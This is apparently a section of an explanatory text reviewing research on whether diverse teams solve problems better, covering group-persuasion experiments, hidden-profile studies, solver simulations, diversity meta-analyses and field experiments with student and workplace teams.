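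The researchers first measured the effect of a single written argument. Of 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading another participant's argument for the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with arguments picked at random from the ones participants had written, 49 per cent switched. Across the two experiments, 39 people who had solved the puzzle read an argument for the wrong answer, and none switched. In the formula, q was about 0.4 to 0.5 and r was close to zero.

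People seem to have judged the arguments by their logic. When the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 people who had the right answer was persuaded by it. People who were very confident in their wrong answer were also about as likely to switch as those who were less sure.

Discussion worked better still in a study by Trouche and colleagues, in which students tried the puzzle alone and then in 22 groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 groups in which at least one member had solved the puzzle alone adopted the right answer, including five in which one person had to persuade others who all agreed on the wrong one. The researchers left out one further group, which rejected a member's correct answer on the grounds that someone such as a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

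Groups may do better than readers of a single argument partly because group members can try more than once to persuade each other. If each attempt had a 45 per cent chance of success, three attempts would persuade 1 − 0.55³ = 83 per cent of people, though those who resist the first argument are probably harder to persuade with the next.

People are much more likely to adopt a correct answer when they hear the argument for it than when they only see the answer. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Ruth would need less argument to convince Ines that her print-shop schedule is better, because Ines can add up the takings and see that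 it earns more.

Groups sometimes choose a confident member's wrong answer over a correct one that can be proved. Trouche and colleagues gave groups of ten-year-olds three arithmetic puzzles. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a member who had the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of 13 did, and the most confident child often prevailed. The same paper describes an experiment in which Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but seven of 12 also did so when it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues also discuss a study by Aramovich and Larson, which found that people who were alone in having the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves if they weren't confident.

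### When each member has only part of the evidence

Members have more difficulty when none of them alone has enough evidence to recognise the best option. In such a problem, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that every member knows favour a worse option, and members can identify the best one only by pooling the facts that each of them alone knows.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The table shows how the researchers divided the facts about the candidates.

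| | Facts all three members received | Further facts each member received alone | All the facts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 good | 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Candidate C | 1 good, 3 bad | 2 good | 7 good, 3 bad |

Each member saw four good points and two bad ones for each of candidates A, B and D, but three good and three bad for C. Candidate C therefore looked like the worst choice to each member, though the full set of facts made C clearly the best.

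Groups usually fail at such problems. In the first experiment of this kind, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did so when the facts were divided. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, summarise Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. The more of their unique facts members pooled, the better their decisions tended to be (a correlation of 0.56). Decision quality was less closely related to how much of the discussion focused on those facts (0.25). These correlations don't prove that pooling facts caused the better decisions, because members who already lean towards the best option have more reason to mention the facts in its favour.

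A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up in discussion than a fact that every member knows. If each of three members has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know will come up 87.5 per cent of the time and a fact only one of them knows will come up 50 per cent of the time. The National Communication Association adds that listeners can't confirm a fact that only the speaker knows, so they may respond less warmly, and the speaker may then not repeat it.

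Groups can also choose badly because members misremember facts. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had financial reasons to choose the best option, yet most groups still chose a worse one, mainly because of such errors. Colleagues could usually correct a mistake about a fact they all knew, but not about one that only the speaker had seen. The students choosing a pilot also had to work from memory. A team whose members can look at their notes may do better than these experiments suggest.

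But pooling the facts may not be enough if people have already taken sides. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, who gave people invented information about which option other group members preferred. Only 28 per cent of them found the best option, compared with 61 per cent of people who were told nothing about others' preferences. In face-to-face groups, 40 per cent succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent when they exchanged preferences first.

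Groups also do better when they believe there is an answer to find. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) reports an experiment in which the clues to a crime were divided among group members. Some groups were told they had enough evidence to determine who was guilty, and 67 per cent of them identified the culprit. Among groups told they did not have enough, 35 per cent did. The groups told they had enough evidence also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues.

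Hidden-profile experiments vary what members know, not how they search for solutions, so they can't show whether heuristic diversity helps. But they show that a team may fail to adopt a better option when none of the other members has the evidence to recognise that it is better.

### Whether disagreement helps

Members who search differently often arrive with different solutions, and the disagreement may itself make a team examine its options more carefully. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by asking each student to choose a pilot, then forming some groups whose members had made the same choice and others whose members had made different choices.

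| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when every member started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts instead of 54 per cent. One group that agreed chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. The evidence is modest, however, because the difference in success rates, between 7 and 26 per cent, only just reached statistical significance. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, when 12 per cent of groups designed to disagree chose the best option, compared with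 24 per cent of groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think this comparison was weak because Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement indirectly, through the facts they gave people, and this didn't work well.

The 62 per cent in the third row is these experiments' closest measure of how often a group adopts one member's better solution. It overstates that member's influence, since 26 per cent of groups succeeded without anyone who favoured C, the best candidate. Members who favoured C couldn't prove their case from their own facts, which made C look worse than the others. That may explain why they persuaded their groups less often than the students who had solved the puzzle about Paul and Linda. The researchers also couldn't assign people to prefer C, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

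How much members disagreed made no detectable difference to their group's success. Groups split two against one succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and groups with three different choices succeeded 43 per cent of the time. But there were fewer than 50 groups of each kind, so the results are consistent with a true difference of up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* similarly concludes from research on reasoning that discussion helps when members have common incentives but disagree. If so, a mixed team could outperform a uniform one because its members argue for longer before choosing, even if they all get stuck on the same solutions. An experimenter would need the members' solo solutions to distinguish this benefit from complementarity.

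### Trusting one's own judgment too much

*Individuals fail to reap the collective benefits of diversity* (Tump and colleagues, 2018) examined differences in how people make a judgment. Participants classified cartoon characters as cooperators or defectors from several cues, only some of them informative. They decided alone, saw the rest of their group's decisions, and then decided again.

People did better after seeing the others' decisions, but groups whose members had more varied beliefs about the cues didn't improve more than other groups. The researchers' simulations showed that the decisions of varied groups did contain better information, but members failed to benefit because they relied too much on their own judgment.

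Suppose three people each classify characters correctly 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the other two both disagree with you, they are right with probability

(0.6² × 0.4) / (0.6² × 0.4 + 0.4² × 0.6) = 0.6,

so you should switch. But if the other two always make the same mistakes because they rely on the same misleading cue, their agreement is worth no more than one person's opinion, and you have no reason to prefer their answer to yours. Differences in belief make agreement among others more informative, but people who almost always keep their first answer lose that benefit.

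The participants saw one another's decisions without scores, so they had little basis for deciding whom to believe. When team members know one another, they may rely on their opinion of the person making a proposal, but this can also go wrong. According to its full title, *If it doesn't help, it doesn't hurt?* reports that exchanging and discussing information harmed gender-diverse teams when members misjudged one another's competence.

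### When members misunderstand each other

A team can also lose a good solution because a member misunderstands it. Hankins and colleagues added this possibility to Hong and Page's simulation. When a solver passes on the position of the best point it has found, the next solver may receive a different position and start from there. The researchers compared teams of the nine best solvers with random teams of nine, on landscapes ranging from rugged to smooth.

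In one version, the error in passing a point from one solver to another was half the Manhattan distance between their lists of steps. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 1, 7) are 14 apart, so the error is 7, and if the first solver passes on point 2, the second starts from point 9. Two random lists with steps of up to 20 differ by about 20 in total, so the typical error was about ten places. In a milder version, the researchers counted only how many positions differed, which limited the error to one and a half places. They also tried random errors, only some of which tended to grow with the difference between solvers.

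Diverse teams usually kept their advantage on rugged landscapes and lost it as the landscapes became smoother, as they do without errors. The main exception was the fixed error that grows with difference. Under relay search, this error made diverse teams worse than teams of the best solvers on every kind of landscape, because each solver inherited the previous error and added another. The damage was smaller when members searched simultaneously, since only one new error occurred per round.

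Some random errors unrelated to difference gave a different pattern. On all but the smoothest landscapes, diverse teams did better with relay search, while the best solvers did better with simultaneous search. This is another reason to doubt the fourth claim, that the way members exchange solutions doesn't change which team wins.

Errors in the hand-off can also help. On the six-point ring, A and B both get stuck at point 3. If A passes on point 3 but B starts from point 4 by mistake, B finds the best solution. The table shows the average score after one hand-off when the second solver starts from the point passed on, and when it starts from the next point along.

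| | Starts from the right point | Starts one place too far | Starts one place too far, but the pair keeps its best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| A, then C | 100 | 30 | 90 |

For A and B, the error frees searches that were stuck at 80 but harms those that had already reached 100. If the pair keeps a record of its best solution, the error only helps. For A and C, the error removes the benefit of their different heuristics. The size of the loss is specific to this small ring, but Hankins and colleagues explain their own results similarly. Errors can stop similar solvers from settling too early on a local optimum, whereas diverse solvers already have a way to escape one and can lose more from errors.

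That explanation doesn't cover all their results, because with relay search three kinds of random error improved diverse teams' performance relative to the best solvers. The researchers found no obvious mechanism for this. The way they generated the errors may partly explain two of the three cases. They drew the received position from a distribution whose average was the true position, so the size of the error depends on how the points happen to be numbered. At point 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32 places for the Poisson distribution and 1,000 for the exponential, and an error that large is more like starting again at random than misunderstanding a colleague.

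Research on human teams gives some support to the idea that differences between members hinder communication. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better (a correlation of 0.42, adjusted for measurement error), but teams shared more when their members were alike (0.22). They also shared more when more members could have made the right decision alone (0.52), so teams tended to share less when they needed each other's information more.

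A correlation of 0.22 is far weaker than the relationship built into the simulation, where error rises in exact proportion to the difference between two members. The studies also mostly measured similarity in traits such as members' jobs and knowledge, not in their heuristics. Canham and colleagues' mixed pairs, who had learned different methods, spent a smaller share of their time checking messages than uniform pairs did, so they don't seem to have needed more clarification.

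Communication also fails differently in human teams than in the simulation. In hidden-profile experiments, members often leave facts out. A team that never hears about a better solution usually keeps the one it has, which corresponds to a low q in the formula. Simulated solvers lose their current solution because they start again from the wrong place. The simulation also leaves out the failures of judgment that Tump and colleagues observed, because Hankins and colleagues assume that everyone who reaches a solution agrees on how good it is.

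The fixed error is therefore probably too pessimistic for people who sit together, can ask questions and have a written copy of the best solution so far. It is more plausible for specialists who hand work from one to the next and rarely speak. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams shared more information when the task had a demonstrably correct answer (a correlation of 0.45) and when the discussion was structured (0.41). Both correlations are larger than the one for similarity. A diverse team may therefore make up for its members' differences by working on problems where they can check each other's answers, or by agreeing in advance how to report their findings.

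## What studies of working teams add

Most of the experiments described so far put strangers together for an hour or two. Members of a working team have months to learn how their colleagues think, and their results matter to an employer or a customer. Researchers have studied many such teams but usually recorded members' ages, degrees and job titles, so the evidence about heuristics is indirect.

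### The average over 615 reports

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, searched in 13 languages, and left out student teams unless the students were doing something like running a real company.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation with performance | 95% interval |
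|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Length of service, job function | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |

All three averages are positive and statistically significant. But the researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and all three are clearly below that.

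Sixty per cent of the correlations in the cognitive category concern education and the rest concern characteristics such as personality, values and intelligence, so none of them concerns heuristics.

Earlier meta-analyses also found weak links, but their averages for demographic and cognitive diversity tended to be slightly negative. In 2012, for example, van Dijk and colleagues reported 0.05 for job-related diversity, −0.02 for demographic diversity and −0.01 for less visible differences such as personality. The change of sign since then matters little because the earlier and later averages are both close to zero.

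Individual articles may give a more favorable impression of diversity. Articles testing whether diversity helps reported more positive correlations than articles that only listed it among their background variables. Wallrich and colleagues also estimate that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations for demographic diversity were published, so the true average for demographic diversity may be even lower.

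### What a correlation of 0.05 means

A correlation of 0.05, slightly larger than any of the three averages, would mean that diversity and performance share 0.25 per cent of their variance (0.05² = 0.0025).

Suppose we pick two teams at random, and diversity and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. The chance that the more diverse team performs better is

P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π = ½ + 0.016 = 51.6 per cent.

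Even if one team is a standard deviation above average in diversity and another is a standard deviation below, the more diverse team does better only 52.8 per cent of the time. A researcher would need about 3,100 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation this small.

However, the correlations vary widely around the averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so more diverse teams do noticeably better in some settings and noticeably worse in others.

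### Complex and creative work

The fifth claim is that diversity helps only when the problem is hard. Wallrich and colleagues found that cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more positively with team performance on complex tasks, though demographic diversity did not. This fits the claim, as does the older analysis by Bowers, Pharmer and Salas, which found that uniform teams did better on simple tasks and mixed teams did better on difficult ones.

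But the support is weak. Even on complex tasks, the average correlations were below 0.1, and complexity explained almost none of the variation among them. After the researchers controlled for other features of the studies, complexity had only a marginally significant effect for cognitive diversity and no detectable effect for job-related diversity.

They also defined complexity differently from the model, rating tasks by the education or professional expertise they require, so professional sport counted as highly complex. Scheduling fifteen print jobs would probably count as simple because nobody needs a degree to do it, although most people would get stuck. A task can demand years of training and still have one standard method that works nearly every time. In Hong and Page's terms that task is easy, and varied heuristics would add nothing.

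The average correlation was somewhat higher for outcomes related to creativity and innovation (0.056) than for other outcomes (0.020). Research and development teams had a similar average of 0.058.

The link between diversity and performance also varied slightly with national culture. For cognitive diversity, it was more positive in countries lower in collectivism, where people put less weight on the group relative to the individual. For diversity in general, it was more positive in countries lower in power distance, where people are less accepting of unequal power. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that members with different views are more likely to be heard when authority is shared. That would fit the experiments in which groups failed to use a member's better answer, but a country's average attitude is a crude guide to how a particular team makes decisions.

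In the meta-analysis, neither interdependence (how closely members have to work together) nor how long the team had existed made a substantial difference to the relationship between diversity and performance. If diverse teams gain because members improve one another's solutions, they should gain more when their work requires frequent exchange, but no such pattern was detectable. Teams in Aggarwal and Woolley's laboratory experiments might have made better use of their different styles with more time, but the meta-analysis gives no general support for that idea.

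### Why these correlations reveal little about heuristics

Most of the data are observational. If a company gives its hardest projects to its most varied teams, those teams will fail more often, and diversity will look harmful even if it helps. If successful companies can afford to recruit more widely, diversity will be correlated with success even if it did not contribute to it. Top management teams make up 43 per cent of the data, and researchers often judge them by the company's financial results, which depend on much more than how the managers solve problems.

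The correlations also combine any gain from different ideas with any loss from conflict. In a 2021 meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise, Triana and colleagues found that teams more diverse in personality, values and culture had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), but performed about the same as other teams (−0.01). Better ideas may have made up for these problems, or the problems may have been too mild to affect performance.

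A correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits. If teams with diversity scores of 1, 2 and 3 earn 50, 70 and 50 points, the correlation is zero, although the middle team did much better. Of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis, only 33 tested for a curve. Those that predicted one usually reported at least partial support, most often for an inverted U. But only one of the articles properly tested whether performance fell again at higher diversity.

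Wallrich and colleagues accept that correlations can't establish causes, but argue that strong causal effects should still produce a visible correlation. For the characteristics they studied, this is a good argument. If recruiting people with different degrees greatly improved most teams, it would be odd for the correlation to average 0.02 across so many studies. The few laboratory experiments in their data did not give significantly different results from the other studies.

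The argument is much weaker for heuristics, because a strong effect can look close to zero when researchers measure a poor substitute. Suppose diversity of heuristics correlates at 0.3 with performance, which would make it important, and at 0.1 with diversity of degrees. If degrees affect performance only through heuristics, diversity of degrees should correlate with performance at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. That is within the interval Wallrich and colleagues report for cognitive diversity. Their correction for measurement error doesn't solve this problem, because an employer can record everyone's degree perfectly and still not know how they search for solutions.

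### Student companies in Amsterdam

Field experiments avoid the problem of teams choosing their own members. *Ability Dispersion and Team Performance* (Hoogendoorn, Parker and van Praag, 2014) gives a detailed account of a field experiment with student companies. The experiment was also published in a journal in 2017 as *Smart or Diverse Start-up Teams?* As part of their first-year course, 573 students in 49 teams of about twelve spent an academic year running real companies. Each team sold shares, chose and marketed a product, and paid taxes.

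The researchers first gave the students the Raven test, in which people choose the missing figure in a series of patterns. Students had 20 minutes for 36 patterns and solved 18.6 on average. The researchers then divided each class into quarters by score and formed two teams from it. In some classes, they put the top two quarters in one team and the bottom two in the other. In other classes, they put the top and bottom quarters in one team and the two middle quarters in the other, so the teams had similar average ability but very different spreads of ability.

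They measured the spread as the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a team's scores divided by their average. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.47.

| Spread of ability | Teams | Average sales | Average profit | Teams that made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 12 | €714 | −€94 | 42% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 24 | €1,140 | €115 | 63% |
| Above 0.30 | 13 | €636 | −€37 | 62% |

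Profits followed an inverted U, peaking at a spread of about 0.25. Profit was about €200 higher there than at a spread of 0.20 or 0.30, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. The researchers also fitted separate lines on either side of the peak, which is a better test than most studies of curved relationships use. However, they chose the dividing point using the same data, so the test is less strict than it looks.

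The curve for sales is less reliable, because it was no longer statistically significant under methods less sensitive to outliers. One team sold more than €5,000 of goods, over five times the average. Teams with the widest spread were also about as likely to make a profit as those in the middle, so on that measure performance seems to have levelled off. Wallrich and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which more diverse teams did better, without mentioning that profits declined beyond the peak. Since the peak was close to the average spread of 0.22, a straight line through the results would have shown little of the pattern.

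A team's average ability had no detectable effect on its results. This is only weak support for the second claim, that a diverse team can beat an abler one. With 49 teams, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.39 or larger, so a moderate effect of ability could have gone undetected.

The researchers varied skill diversity, not heuristic diversity, although they compare their work with Hong and Page's model. They explain their results by the division of labour. In their model, members of similar ability form sub-teams that take on different tasks, so the company doesn't put too many people on one job. When ability varies too much, too many members end up on less valuable tasks. Effort could also have played a part, since teams with a moderate spread of ability dismissed the fewest members, and members were usually dismissed for shirking.

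### Teams from different fields

Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, varied what team members had studied. They randomly assigned 872 students and graduates of one university to 218 teams of four. Participants came from eight fields, including law, engineering, design and nursing. Each team had three weeks to design a digital game that also used physical spaces or objects, and twelve executives rated each design without knowing who had produced it.

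Teams with intermediate diversity scored about one point out of ten higher than entirely uniform or highly mixed teams. The best teams had two members from one relevant field and two from another, such as two designers and two engineers. Having only one person from a relevant field made no detectable difference.

In relay search, one different member can be enough to get the team unstuck, as solver C does when solver A is stuck. A lone designer among three engineers may have had no useful improvement to offer, or may have had one that the engineers didn't take up. The executives' ratings don't show which happened.

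The ratings also reflect both the quality of ideas and the ability to finish, because Boudreau and Kaushik gave a score of zero to any design that a team failed to submit or complete. If completed designs averaged five points, a failure rate 20 percentage points higher would by itself produce a one-point gap. The researchers credit the balanced teams with better coordination and momentum. They estimate that subgroups within teams accounted for 54 per cent of the variation their model explained, and diversity of knowledge itself for about 6 per cent. The model explained almost a quarter of all the variation in results, so diversity of knowledge accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the total.

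Among teams whose designs were of equal quality, the more diverse teams produced more novel designs. A wider range of training may therefore have led to more unusual ideas without making them better. This could have happened because members knew different facts, even if they all searched for solutions in the same way.

### Identity and ways of working

Other field experiments have varied team members' identities. *Diversity and Team Performance in a Kenyan Organization* (2021) describes one in which a non-profit's door-to-door canvassers worked with randomly assigned teammates and supervisors. Ethnic differences between teammates lowered performance, while differences between a team and its supervisor often improved it. Canvassers work through a list of people to visit, so the experiment is better evidence about cooperation than about solving problems.

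Contreras Silva, Orsini and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the mix of genders and native languages in small teams of postgraduates, who worked on research assignments for three months (*Effects of team diversity on individual performance and voice*). According to LSE's *Do diverse teams work better?*, the effect of diversity depended on the format of collaboration as well as on who was in the team. This is a reason to be cautious about the fourth claim, but we can't infer the students' heuristics from their gender and native language.

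*Systematic determinants of group and team performance in a portfolio allocation task* (Evans and Schneider, 2026) describes a registered experiment that varies both thinking style and communication. The plan was to recruit 600 people, mainly private investors, and pair them so that partners' preferences for analysis or intuition were either as similar or as different as possible. Some pairs would choose shares separately and have their portfolios pooled, others would do the same but could discuss their choices, and the rest would have to agree on a single portfolio. Each pair would aim for a high return relative to risk.

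With 50 pairs in each of the six conditions, the experiment could detect only a large difference between formats in how much diversity helps. Pooling different shares also tends to reduce risk, even if neither investor improves the other's choices, much as averaging the marble guesses reduced error. The pairs who never communicate are a useful comparison because any advantage of mixed pairs among them must come from pooling alone.
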